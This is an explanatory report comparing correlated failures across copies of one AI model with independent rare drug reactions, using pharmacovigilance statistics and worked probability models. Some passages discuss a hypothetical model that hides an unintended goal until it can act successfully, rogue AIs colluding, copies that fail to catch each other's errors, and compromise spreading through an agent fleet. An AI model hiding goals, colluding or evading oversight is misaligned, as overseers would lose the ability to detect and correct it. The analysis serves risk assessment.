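# Correlated failure in copies of one AI model and independent drug reactions in patients

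## What a rare drug reaction and a rare model failure are

Correlated failure means that several things fail together more often than chance would produce, usually because something they share went wrong. Rare drug reactions mostly lack this pattern. A medicine that suits nearly everyone may badly injure a few people, and it tends to injure them one at a time, for reasons that lie in their own bodies. An AI model may also behave well almost always and badly on occasion, but companies run one model in thousands of simultaneous sessions, and whatever makes one session fail might make many fail together. Rare AI failures may therefore be a different kind of risk from rare drug reactions, or the two may differ only in degree, since patients have things in common too. Drug regulators have established methods for dealing with rare harms, and how far those methods apply to AI depends on which view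 is right.

### Two types of drug reaction

The World Health Organization defines an adverse drug reaction as a harmful and unintended response to a drug at the doses doctors normally use, which excludes overdoses. The most common way of sorting these reactions began with Rawlins and Thompson, who proposed two types in 1977, according to the 2026 review *Adverse Drug Reaction Trajectories in Older Adults*. Later authors added four more, for such things as delayed effects and withdrawal, but only the first two matter for the comparison with AI.

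Type A reactions follow from the drug's known effects. Anticoagulants such as warfarin make blood clot less readily, and a patient whose blood clots too little may bleed. A pharmacologist could predict this from the drug's mechanism alone. These reactions also usually depend on the dose, so a doctor can often give the drug again, in a smaller amount or more slowly, without bringing the reaction back.

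Type B reactions, also called idiosyncratic, do not follow from the drug's known pharmacology. The way penicillin kills bacteria, for example, gives no reason to expect that a particular patient will go into anaphylaxis, a sudden and sometimes fatal allergic reaction. These reactions depend on the patient, and *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guidance document from the FDA, the US drug regulator, explains "idiosyncratic" as dependent on the individual person's constitution. The drugs that caused most severe liver injuries had shown no clear liver toxicity in animals, and the injuries were generally not related to the dose.

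The distinction between type A and type B reactions is not sharp. *Reclassifying Anaphylaxis to Neuromuscular Blocking Agents Based on the Presumed Patho-Mechanism* points out that some type B reactions turn out to be predictable and dose-dependent. Type B reactions are also not always rare. Abacavir, an HIV drug, causes a hypersensitivity syndrome in 5–8% of patients, according to de Malet Pintos-Fonseca, Riesco-Dávila and colleagues (2025) in *Association between HLA alleles and adverse drug reactions. Mechanisms involved*, though a genetic test before treatment now prevents nearly all cases.

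Most type B reactions are much less common than that, but good overall figures are hard to find. Manson, van den Hout and Guchelaar (2021), in *Genotyping for HLA Risk Alleles to Prevent Drug Hypersensitivity Reactions*, give a range of 1.8 to 4.2 cases of drug hypersensitivity per 1,000 hospital admissions, which they take from Asian studies because almost no such figures exist for European populations. The range is a rate per admission for all drugs combined, among people ill enough to be in hospital, so it doesn't measure the risk of starting one particular medicine. The risk of a single severe reaction to a single drug may be far lower. Most of the drugs that regulators or manufacturers withdrew because of liver damage had caused death or a liver transplant in no more than 1 in 10,000 users.

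### Why trials miss rare reactions

Trials before approval can miss rare drug reactions mainly because they include too few people. A company that applies to sell a new drug in the United States has typically studied it in 1,000 to 3,000 people. If a reaction affects 1 person in 10,000, the expected number of cases among 3,000 people is 0.3, so the most likely result is no cases.

Other features of trials make rare reactions even harder to detect. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, note that most trials enrol enough patients to show whether a drug works, which can be far fewer than are needed to detect a rare harm. Entry criteria may exclude the people who would react, and follow-up may end before a slow reaction appears. Van Den Driessche and Fourches (2018), in *Adverse drug reactions triggered by the common HLA-B\*57:01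 variant*, describe immune reactions as rarely seen during clinical trials and extremely hard to forecast.

A trial with no cases still tells us something, and the rule of three says how much. Suppose a reaction strikes a fraction p of patients. One patient escapes it with probability 1 − p, and all n patients in a trial escape it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of a completely clean trial:

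(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n independent trials show no event, the event's rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The approximation is good once n passes 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, aimed the rule at surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication, and who might conclude from such a record that the risk was zero.

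For a drug trial with 3,000 patients and no cases, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. The trial has made any rate above that implausible and has said little about rates below it. The same formula gives the chance that such a trial misses a reaction altogether:

| True rate of the reaction | Expected cases among 3,000 patients | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
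| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 74% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 97% |

So a trial of this size has about a three in four chance of showing no cases of a reaction that harms 1 user in 10,000. If a million people then take the drug, about a hundred of them will have the reaction. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case in the trial, the company would need to enrol 30,000 patients.

For liver injury, regulators can partly get around this by looking for a milder, more common warning sign. In a Hy's Law case, blood tests show both damaged liver cells and raised bilirubin, a waste product that a healthy liver clears, and nothing other than the drug explains the combination. About one in ten of these cases progresses to liver failure that ends in death or a transplant. If 3,000 well-observed patients produce no Hy's Law cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 for the rate of such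 cases, and the FDA divides by ten to get an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for severe injury. The limit for severe injury therefore depends on the one-in-ten ratio as well as on the trial.

The warning sign can reveal a rare danger even in a small trial, as it did with the painkiller bromfenac. Two of the 1,195 patients who took it in trials had the sign, which implied severe injury in about 1 in 5,000 to 10,000 long-term users. The FDA approved the drug in July 1997 for short-term use only, but doctors prescribed it for longer. Reports of liver failure arrived within six months, and bromfenac left the market in June 1998. Later estimates put the rate of acute liver failure at around 1 in 10,000, close to what the two mild cases had implied.

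Where no such warning sign exists, the bound alone can be nearly useless. Hammad and colleagues imagine 6,000 patients followed for six months each, or 3,000 person-years, without a case of liver failure. The rule excludes a rate above 1 per 1,000 person-years. But if the rate in people who take no drug is 1 per 100,000 person-years, the drug could multiply the risk almost a hundredfold and still stay within that bound.

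### What copies of a model share

The AI systems in this report are large language models. Such a model takes in text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The scores depend on the text and the model's weights, billions of numbers that were adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model is in use. A copy is one running session of the model, and all copies have the same weights.

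Copies of one AI model have identical weights. In April 2024, after users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic described how the company runs the model, in a reply that Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Clinton said that the weights are stored in one static file, which tens of thousands of identical servers load from a frozen original, and that the file never changes after loading. This is a company's own account of one model, but serving many users from one fixed set of weights is ordinary practice. A conversation does not alter the weights, so a serious mistake by one copy does not change the others.

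Copies differ in several other ways, most of all in their context, which is everything a copy has been given to read when it acts: its instructions, the conversation so far, any files, and tool results. One copy may be reading a tax return while another reads a bug report. Many copies can share parts of their context, as when a company puts the same instructions at the top of every session, but the rest varies with the user and the task.

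Copies also differ in their tools and permissions. Tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands, let the model's output have effects beyond the screen. Permissions limit how the tools can be used. If two copies both produce a command to delete a folder, but only one has permission to delete anything, that copy deletes the folder and the other gets an error message.

The last difference is chance. Software turns the model's scores into probabilities and then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the drawn token to the context and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the leading candidate. With scores z₁, z₂ and so on, and temperature T, the probability of token i is

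exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ the sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal, with a score of 5, and one that begins a harmful answer, with a score of 2. At temperature 1, the harmful answer has a chance of about 5%. That chance falls to about 1 in 400 at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 18% at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top-scoring token.

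This is why the same context can give different outputs. Two copies given the same text compute the same scores but can draw different tokens. Each token becomes part of the text that copy reads next, so one early difference can lead to very different outputs. Even at temperature 0, outputs sometimes differ because a server's arithmetic may round slightly differently depending on which other requests it is handling, and a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores highest.

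A model failure is an output or action that does harm and that the developer did not intend. Some failures, such as an invented reference in an answer about an obscure subject, are common and unsurprising to anyone who knows how these systems work. These somewhat resemble type A reactions, while the rare ones are closer to type B. For example, an assistant might process invoices correctly for months, then send a customer's bank details to a stranger after processing an invoice with a strangely worded line. That line is a trigger, a feature of the context that sharply raises the chance of a given failure. The per-context failure probability, written q, is the chance that one copy produces the failure in a fixed context. Researchers can estimate q by running the same context many times and counting how often the failure occurs.

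"Rare" can therefore describe two different situations with the same overall failure rate. If a model fails once in 10,000 sessions, every context might have a q of 1 in 10,000, so each failure could have happened in any of them. Or one context in 10,000 might have a q close to 1 and the rest a q of 0. A developer who finds one failure can start to tell these situations apart by running that context another hundred times. The failure will almost certainly not recur in the first case, but will recur nearly every time in the second.

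### Independence

Two events are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose a house has two lamps, and each goes dark on 1 night in 1,000. If the only cause is bulbs burning out independently, both lamps go dark on the same night about once in a million nights (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If the only cause is a power cut, both go dark together on 1 night in 1,000. A record of just one lamp would look the same in either case. The power cut is a shared cause, which is one event or condition that raises the chance of failure for many things together.

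The rule of three assumes independence. Multiplying 1 − p by itself n times is valid only if one patient's avoiding the reaction doesn't change the probability that the next patient will avoid it.

### The comparison

In this comparison, the drug corresponds to the model's weights and the patient to the context. A factory presses one formula into millions of practically identical tablets, and servers load one file of weights into thousands of copies. Patients differ in their genes, illnesses and other medicines, just as contexts differ from one use to the next. Whatever makes a patient susceptible corresponds to the trigger, and the reaction corresponds to the failure. Not every susceptible patient reacts, just as a copy that meets a trigger does not always fail. The clinical trial corresponds to the developer's tests before release, and pharmacovigilance, the collection and analysis of reports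 of harm from medicines already in use, corresponds to the study of incidents after release. A copy is more like a dose than a patient, so two copies that read the same context correspond to one patient who takes the drug twice.

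## The case that copies fail together and patients one by one

An idiosyncratic drug reaction in one patient normally doesn't change the next patient's risk. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, so a weakness in those weights is present in every copy. Most copies avoid failing only because they haven't encountered the trigger, which is often text, and the same text can reach thousands of copies in a day.

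Every copy that reads a given context has the same probability q of failing, so when a trigger reaches many copies at once, a fraction q of them should fail at about the same time. The number that fail together depends on q and on how many copies receive the trigger at once, both of which have to be measured.

### Many copies of few models

The worry about correlated failure predates today's language models. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) describe how people compare a screening algorithm shared by many employers or lenders to farmland planted with one crop, which an unexpected shock can ruin. They also prove that, even without a shock, sharing an algorithm can make the firms' decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternatives for each firm alone.

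The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the idea to general-purpose AI. A small number of models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and a fault in one model can affect every application that depends on it. The consequences may vary between applications because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, they depend on local safeguards and conditions.

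Cost is a reason to expect this concentration to last. Training a leading model is far more expensive than running it, so a company that has trained one will usually run more copies of it rather than train a new model for each job. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to rent an existing model than to build their own. Those that build their own have reason to imitate a method that has already worked, because a failed training run wastes a lot of money.

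However, companies often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on data for a particular task. This usually changes the weights, so two fine-tuned versions are no longer copies in the strict sense, and one may fail where the other doesn't. Calling a population of AI systems "uniform" is therefore vague unless one specifies whether the algorithm, the training data or the behaviour is uniform. The original model's flaws will probably survive fine-tuning that mostly directs a general system towards a task, but they may not survive fine-tuning that reshapes how the system behaves.

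The argument is more serious if the shared flaw is a goal. Suppose training has left a model with an aim that its developer did not intend, and the model acts on this aim only when it is likely to succeed. Every copy would have the same aim and would tend to make the same judgment about when to act. The developer might then never get the early warning that a copy acting too soon would have given. But if the model were bad at hiding its aim, every copy would be equally bad at it, and a test before release or a clumsy first attempt could expose them all.

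### Copies that check one another

Shared weaknesses are a particular problem when people use several copies to catch the mistakes of one, because all the copies may miss the same mistake. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* uses the term "monoculture collapse" for a failure that can happen in systems of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), where one hostile prompt or unusual case may make all the agents fail at once. Because the agents then agree with each other, their shared error looks like confirmation.

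Suppose three reviewers each miss 1 fraudulent payment in 10. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 1 in 1,000. If they always miss the same frauds, all three miss 1 in 10, and the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first missed.

Reviewers are an unusually favourable case for the argument because they all read the same material. Ten thousand copies working for different customers on unrelated tasks may read very little of the same text, so evidence about reviewers doesn't directly apply to them.

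For some purposes, a designer should treat any number of copies as one source of information. Copies tend to give the same answer to the same question, even when it is wrong, and they may support each other's false claims even when they have read different things. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which a second instance of the same model added almost no independent evidence.

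Some safeguards can still work between copies. Copies that cannot exchange messages freely will struggle to coordinate on anything that depends on new information, and copies without a shared clock will struggle to act at the same moment. But these restrictions only make cooperation harder, and copies that fail because they all read the same trigger don't need to cooperate.

A blog post, *“Redundant” AI alignment*, models a more ambitious use of redundancy, in which many superhuman AIs each look after a different person and try to shut down any AI that goes out of control. Each AI's capability is drawn independently from the same distribution. If the AIs cannot combine their efforts, only a more capable AI can stop a rogue one, so the outcome depends on whether the most capable AI goes rogue. Adding AIs then doesn't help, unless more capable AIs are less likely to go rogue. If the AIs can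 pool their capabilities perfectly, adding more almost always helps.

An intermediate version uses the author's guesses, including an average 5% chance that any one AI goes out of control. With 200 AIs, the chance of catastrophe is 1% or less with high confidence while their capabilities are fairly similar, but it is quite likely to be above 10% once their capabilities have drifted far apart.

The post acknowledges leaving out two complications: the AIs' capabilities might not be independent, and rogue AIs might secretly help each other. A related problem is that identical copies may all go rogue for the same reason. Suppose ten copies each have a 5% chance of going out of control, and the others can contain the rogues unless the rogues are a majority. If the copies go rogue independently, the chance of a rogue majority is about 1 in 360,000. If one shared cause determines whether all ten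 go rogue, the chance is 5%, and it would still be 5% with a thousand copies.

### One average, two patterns

If 10,000 copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given day, the expected number of failures is one a day, whether the copies fail independently or always together. With independent failures, most days would have between zero and three, but if the copies always fail together, all 10,000 would fail on the same day, on average once every 10,000 days, with no failures in between.

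| | Independent copies | Perfectly correlated copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with no failures | 37% | 99.99% |
| Chance of ten or more failures in a day | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance that all 10,000 fail in a day | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

If copies failed independently, a day with ten or more failures would happen about once in 25,000 years. Perfectly correlated copies would all fail on the same day, once every 27 years on average. The average failure rate, which people usually quote when they call a failure rare, is the same in both cases.

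### A trigger that reaches some copies

Real copies will fall between these extremes, and a simple calculation covers the whole range. Suppose a trigger arises on a fraction s of days. On such a day, each copy meets the trigger with probability e, called the exposure share. A copy that meets it fails with probability q.

A particular copy fails on a particular day only if the trigger arises, the copy meets it and the copy then fails. The probability of this, p, is

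p = s × e × q = seq

Now take two copies. Both fail if the trigger arises, which has probability s, and each of them then meets it and fails, which has probability eq for each. The chance that both fail is therefore s(eq)². If the copies were independent, it would be p², or s²(eq)². The difference is the covariance:

s(eq)² − s²(eq)² = s(1 − s)(eq)²

If a failure counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, the variance of a single copy's outcome is p(1 − p). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the pairwise correlation, ρ, which measures how much more often two copies fail together than they would if their failures were independent. It is 0 when failures are independent and 1 when the copies always fail together.

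ρ = s(1 − s)(eq)² ÷ [seq(1 − seq)] = eq(1 − s) ÷ (1 − seq)

When s is small, 1 − s and 1 − seq are both close to 1, so ρ is about eq. A rarer trigger therefore lowers the average number of failures but leaves the correlation almost unchanged. When e and q are both 1, ρ is exactly 1, as it is for the perfectly correlated copies.

The last step is to find how much the total number of failures varies from day to day. The variance of a total is the sum of the variances of its N parts plus the covariances of all N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Each copy contributes p(1 − p) and each pair contributes ρp(1 − p), so

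variance = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If the copies failed independently, the number of failures would have a variance of Np(1 − p). The real variance is this value multiplied by the term in brackets, and statisticians call the increase variance inflation.

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies. A trigger arises on 1 day in 1,000 (s = 0.001), reaches 1% of the copies (e = 0.01) and makes 30% of those fail (q = 0.3). The average is 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3 failures a day. On a trigger day, 1,000 copies meet the trigger and about 300 of them fail. None fail on other days. If the copies failed independently with the same average, a day with five or more failures would come about once in 170 years.

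The correlation in this example is only 0.003, and any two particular copies fail together on about 1 day in 110 million. But the correlation applies to all of the about 5 billion pairs that 100,000 copies form, so the variance is about 301 times what it would be if the copies were independent.

When s is small and N is large, (N − 1)ρ is roughly Neq, the expected number of failures on a trigger day. Variance inflation is therefore about Neq + 1, or 301 when a typical trigger makes 300 copies fail, and independence is then a very poor approximation. But if a model has thousands of unrelated triggers and each usually reaches a single copy, Neq is small and the copies fail almost as independently as patients do.

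Two assumptions make the formula this simple. One is that no copy fails without the trigger. If independent background failures add an average of 0.3 a day, the overall average doubles and ρ falls by about half, but the trigger still causes 300 failures when it occurs. A lower correlation can therefore simply reflect additional unrelated failures.

The formula's other assumption is that, once the trigger has arisen, each copy meets it and fails independently of the rest. This will often be wrong, because if all of one customer's copies read the same file, they will tend to meet the trigger together or not at all. The size of the cluster will then vary more than the formula implies.

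A compromised copy may also compromise other copies, whereas one patient's allergic reaction to penicillin doesn't spread to other patients. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two researchers at the Federal Reserve, calculate how a compromise spreads through a randomly connected fleet of agents. If each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, the outbreak stays small. If the average is 1.5, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of a large fleet.

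### Why more copies do not average the risk away

Risk is usually predictable across a large group. If a million patients each have an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of reacting to a drug, the number of reactions will nearly always be between 70 and 130. A health system can plan for roughly that many cases without knowing which patients will react.

Copies with a shared trigger don't become predictable in this way. To see why, consider the share of copies that fail on a given day, which is the number of failures divided by N. Dividing a quantity by N divides its variance by N², so the variance of this share is

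p(1 − p) × [1/N + (1 − 1/N)ρ]

As N grows, the 1/N terms shrink towards zero, but a remainder of ρp(1 − p) survives. More copies average out the luck of which ones meet the trigger and which of those fail. They don't affect whether the trigger arises that day. In the worked example, with s, e and q fixed, more copies simply mean bigger clusters:

| Copies | Average failures per day | Failures on a trigger day | Variance compared with independent copies |
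|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 3 | 4 times |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 300 | 301 times |
| 10,000,000 | 30 | 30,000 | about 30,000 times |

N correlated copies give the same amount of averaging as N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent ones, a formula that *Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026) applies to pools of medical imaging models. The 100,000 copies in the example are equivalent to about 333 independent ones, and adding more copies could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 334.

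The same arithmetic applies whenever measurements come in groups. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 600 segments of brain recordings, with 20 from each person. If segments from the same person have a correlation of 0.6, the 600 segments contain about as much information as 48 independent ones.

Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for losses. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 1% of days. Each agent's loss comes partly from a shock common to all agents and partly from a shock of its own. As the fleet grows, the individual parts average out, but the expected shortfall per agent levels off above the average loss.

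In a variant of their calculation for irreversible harm, that floor depends on the probability of the shock, the fraction of the fleet exposed to it and the chance that an exposed agent fails. These correspond to s, e and q. In the worked example, trigger days make up a tenth of the worst 1% of days, so the worst 1% average 30 failures a day. Independent copies with the same mean would average about 2.4 a day over their worst 1%.

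Nagaraj and Lee describe their paper as preliminary and their numbers as illustrative. They also assume a common shock exists, so their proof shows what a shared trigger would do to a large fleet, but it is not evidence that real fleets have triggers that reach many agents at once.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) provides some experimental evidence from simulated financial markets that errors fail to cancel. Markets can tolerate many mistaken traders if their mistakes point in different directions. When the simulations gave language-model agents misleading information, the market's tracking error (how far it strayed from where it should have been) was five to seven times as large as with random noise alone, because the agents made their mistakes together. The paper predicts that the effect persists with more agents, but the experiments did not test this.

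### When the same average does more harm

Clustering doesn't always matter. If every failure costs $1,000 and the costs simply add up, 0.3 failures a day cost $300 a day on average, whether they come one at a time or in groups of 300. A company with enough money to survive a day with 300 failures might not care whether they are clustered.

Correlated failures raise the expected harm if losses grow faster than the number of failures. A pharmacy whose ordering assistant fails can borrow stock from its neighbours. But if the assistants at 300 pharmacies fail on the same day, the neighbours have no stock to lend, so each failure does more harm than it would alone.

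Suppose the harm on a given day is the square of the number of failures, so that ten failures are 100 times as bad as one. The expected harm is then the variance of the number of failures plus the square of its mean. For the company with 100,000 copies, this is about 0.39 units a day if the copies are independent and about 90 if they share the trigger. The expected harm is about 230 times greater with a shared trigger, even though the average number of failures is the same. Real harm may not grow as the square of the number of failures, and the difference would be smaller if it grew more slowly.

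Limited capacity to respond has a similar effect. Suppose the company's staff can catch and reverse up to 20 failures a day before they do lasting damage. Independent failures at a rate of 0.3 a day would practically never exceed that limit, so the staff would prevent nearly all the lasting harm. If failures came in clusters, the staff would reverse only 20 of the 300 on a trigger day, about 7%, and the other 280 would do lasting damage.

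In this example, the staff work as well on a bad day as on a normal one. Nagaraj and Lee assume instead that human review becomes overloaded and detection gets worse in the same conditions that make more agents fail.

Insurers know this problem because they depend on claims not all arriving together. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, thinks insurers may be able to absorb one customer's large loss but cannot easily price the correlated losses from a failure at an AI provider. The paper argues that one fault in a model simultaneously affects every customer that deployed it. That is too strong for a fault that appears only with certain prompts, which would affect only the customers whose copies receive them.

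*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives two reasons why failures at one provider may be less damaging than this suggests. Providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps most when a model stops working, because the company can see that it needs to switch, and helps less when the model keeps running but gives plausible wrong answers.

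Clustering can even reduce harm if the first failure does most of the damage. If 300 copies publish the same secret on one day, the last 299 add little harm, whereas 300 separate failures over three years might reveal 300 different secrets.

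## The case that patients share causes too

The opposing view is that rare drug reactions and rare model failures differ only in degree. Patients can also share a gene, a dosing schedule or the factory that made their drug. If one of these is dangerous, many patients may react for the same reason, just as many copies of a model may fail when given the same trigger. On this view, patients look independent only because their bodies vary and they start the drug on different days, neither of which is guaranteed.

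### Independence depends on what stays fixed

Patients are independent only once their shared causes are fixed. Suppose a shared cause is present in a fraction s of months. A patient's risk is p₁ in those months and p₀ in the others, and within any one month patients react independently of each other. The covariance between two patients treated in the same month is then

s(1 − s)(p₁ − p₀)²

The same mathematics applies to drug reactions and software failures, and the covariance for copies in the previous section is the special case where p₀ is 0 and p₁ is eq.

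Suppose a group of hospitals gives a drug to 10,000 patients a month. The drug normally harms 1 patient in 10,000, but one month in 100 a bad batch raises the risk to 1 in 100. The hospitals see about one reaction in an ordinary month and about 100 in a bad one. The correlation between two patients is about 0.005, higher than the 0.003 in the earlier example of 100,000 copies. Yet a five-year record has a 55% chance of containing no bad batch, and its reactions would then look independent. A long run of isolated reactions is therefore weak evidence that later ones will be isolated too.

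The simple model of copies has the same structure. If members of both populations are independent given their shared causes, the populations differ only in how often those causes arise, how many patients or copies they reach (e) and how likely each one is to be harmed (q). Some drug disasters and some well-studied genes give rough estimates of e and q for patients.

### A gene in common

Some type B reactions depend on a gene variant, or allele, that many people carry. HLA genes encode proteins that display fragments of other proteins on the surface of a cell, where immune cells inspect them. Zhou, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *Opportunities and Challenges of Population Pharmacogenomics* that there are more than 35,000 HLA alleles, and that researchers have linked only about a hundred of them to idiosyncratic reactions. One of these is HLA-B\*57:01. *Parsing interindividual drug variability*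 explains that the HIV drug abacavir binds to the protein this allele encodes and changes the shape of the groove that holds the fragments. The immune system may then attack cells that carry the altered protein.

The main trial of genetic screening for this reaction was PREDICT-1. Mallal, Phillips and colleagues (2008), in *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir*, enrolled 1,956 patients in 19 countries and randomly divided them into two groups. In one group, they tested patients for the allele before treatment and withheld abacavir from carriers. In the other, they gave abacavir without using the test results. Overall, 5.6% of the patients carried the allele.

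Doctors diagnosed the reaction in 3.4% of the screened patients and 7.8% of the unscreened ones. But its symptoms, such as fever, rash and nausea, can also come from an infection or another HIV drug, so the researchers used a skin patch test to check each diagnosis. They confirmed 23 reactions among 842 unscreened patients (2.7%) and none among 802 screened patients. GlaxoSmithKline, the company that sold abacavir, paid for the trial, but neither the doctors who diagnosed the reactions nor the committee that scored the patch tests knew who carried the allele.

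All 23 patients with a confirmed reaction were carriers. The unscreened group had 48 carriers with usable results, so about 48% of carriers reacted. Counting unconfirmed diagnoses too gives 61%. In the terms used for copies, e is 0.056 and q is about 0.48, and their product is the 2.7% that the trial observed. Screening reduces e to nearly zero among the people who take the drug. US care guidelines have included screening since 2008, according to *HLA-B\*57:01 screening and hypersensitivity reaction to abacavir between 1999 and 2016* (Mounzer, Hsu and colleagues, 2019).

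Susukida, Kuwahara and colleagues (2021), in *Regulation of the immune tolerance system*, investigated why half the carriers tolerate the drug, using mice that carried a version of the human allele. Abacavir alone did not give these mice a rash. They developed inflamed ears within a week only after the researchers had disabled two of the mechanisms that restrain immune attacks, by removing one class of immune cell and deleting the gene for a protein called PD-1. Mice with a closely related HLA allele stayed well even without these restraints. The mice had about three times the highest drug concentration seen in patients, so the experiment shows that immune restraint can determine who reacts, but not how often it does so in people.

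So q means something slightly different for carriers and for copies. Researchers can measure q for copies by running the same context repeatedly, but they cannot repeat the exposure in a patient, partly because taking abacavir again after a reaction may be life-threatening. The 48% figure is an average over carriers, some of whom may have been almost certain to react and others almost certain not to.

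For other drugs, a much smaller share of carriers react. Carbamazepine, which treats epilepsy and stabilises mood, can cause Stevens-Johnson syndrome and toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin blisters and peels off, sometimes fatally. The risk is strongly associated with another allele, HLA-B\*15:02. *Carbamazepine-induced toxic effects and HLA-B\*1502 screening in Taiwan* (2011) reports a trial that recruited 4,877 people from 23 hospitals. The researchers advised the 7.7% who carried the allele not to take the drug, and telephoned participants every week for two months. None of the non-carriers who took carbamazepine developed either condition, whereas Taiwan's past rate of 0.23% implied about ten cases. The trial had no randomised control group, so its result is less secure than that of PREDICT-1, but chance is unlikely to explain the absence of those ten cases.

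Estimates of q for carbamazepine vary. Zhou, Park and colleagues give 5.6%. The Taiwanese figures imply about 3% if every past case was in a carrier (0.23% ÷ 7.7%). Manson and colleagues used a value below 1% to estimate the benefits of testing in the Netherlands. All are far below the 48% for abacavir.

The proportion of people with each allele differs greatly between populations. Zhou, Park and colleagues report allele frequencies, which are lower than the proportion of carriers because everyone has two copies of the gene and needs only one copy of the allele to be a carrier. If the allele frequency is f, the proportion of carriers is 1 − (1 − f)², which gives these values:

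| Allele and drug | Population | Allele frequency | Carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLA-B\*57:01, abacavir | India and Sri Lanka | up to 8–10% | up to 15–19% |
| | Europe | 3–5% | 6–10% |
| | Japan, South Korea, Saudi Arabia | under 1% | under 2% |
| HLA-B\*15:02, carbamazepine | Philippines | up to 22% | up to 39% |
| | China | 3.8% | 7.5% |
| | India | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| | Japan | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| | European and African ancestry | absent | practically none |

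Reactions therefore cluster by ancestry. In the Philippines, Vietnam and several neighbouring countries, doctors would have to test fewer than 85 people starting carbamazepine to prevent one severe skin reaction, while in Europe they would have to test more than 9,000. Suppose half of a drug's users live where 39% of people carry the allele, the other half live where nobody does, and 5.6% of carriers react. The correlation between reactions in two users from the same place is then about 0.011, more than three times the value for the copies in the earlier example.

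Reactions cluster much more strongly within families. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of an HLA gene, so if one person carries a rare allele, a brother or sister has roughly a 50% chance of carrying it too. With the PREDICT-1 figures, if one sibling has reacted to abacavir, the chance that another would react is about 25%, compared with 2.7% for a stranger. The correlation between siblings is about 0.23 if carriers in the same family react independently. Siblings may also share other factors that make carriers react, which would raise the correlation.

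But none of this makes reactions simultaneous. The allele is always present in the population, so s is 1 and the formula for ρ gives 0. The total number of reactions is therefore easy to predict. If 10,000 unscreened people like those in PREDICT-1 started abacavir, about 270 would react, and the number would rarely be more than about 30 higher or lower. The danger is greater if nobody knows about the allele and the drug reaches a new population, because the reaction rate may then jump unexpectedly.

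Reactions are also spread out because patients start treatment on different dates. In the Netherlands, 873 people started abacavir in 2019, and Manson and colleagues estimate that 28 of them would have reacted without screening, or about one every two weeks nationwide. But symptoms begin soon after the first dose. Among unscreened patients with confirmed reactions in PREDICT-1, the median delay was 8 days, and the middle half of cases began between days 5 and 10. If all 873 Dutch patients had started unscreened on the same day, about 14 would have fallen ill within one week. So the gaps between their reactions would come mainly from their prescription dates, as the opposing view claims.

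### A bad batch of heparin

Heparin stops blood from clotting, and hospitals use it in dialysis and heart surgery. Manufacturers usually extract it from the intestines of pigs. In late 2007, American patients who had just received heparin began to have sudden falls in blood pressure, nausea and swelling of the face, and some died. The cause was oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which resembled heparin so closely that no one had noticed it in the supply.

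The contaminant activates kallikrein, an enzyme in the blood. Kallikrein releases bradykinin, a small molecule that widens blood vessels and makes them leak. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2012), an FDA study, describes this pathway and notes that the contaminant lowered blood pressure in pigs. It also states that the contaminant was "found in up to 30% of suspect lots". This probably refers to the contaminant's share of the material in a lot, since the paper later compares lots with more and less than 20% contaminant.

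The affected heparin came from one major manufacturer. *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) reports that the manufacturer recalled nine lots of multi-dose vials on 17 January 2008 and the rest of its multi-dose and single-dose vials on 28 February. The paper also cites an FDA estimate that up to half of the heparin in the United States came from this manufacturer. Not every lot was contaminated, so the exposure share, e, was probably below 0.5.

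Figures for the harm differ because they measure different things. Zhou, Chen and colleagues compare hundreds of adverse events with millions of contaminated doses. Kaiser and colleagues write of millions of patients, which would mean even more doses, since dialysis patients receive heparin repeatedly. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* (Vilanova, Vairo and colleagues, 2019) lists 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions.

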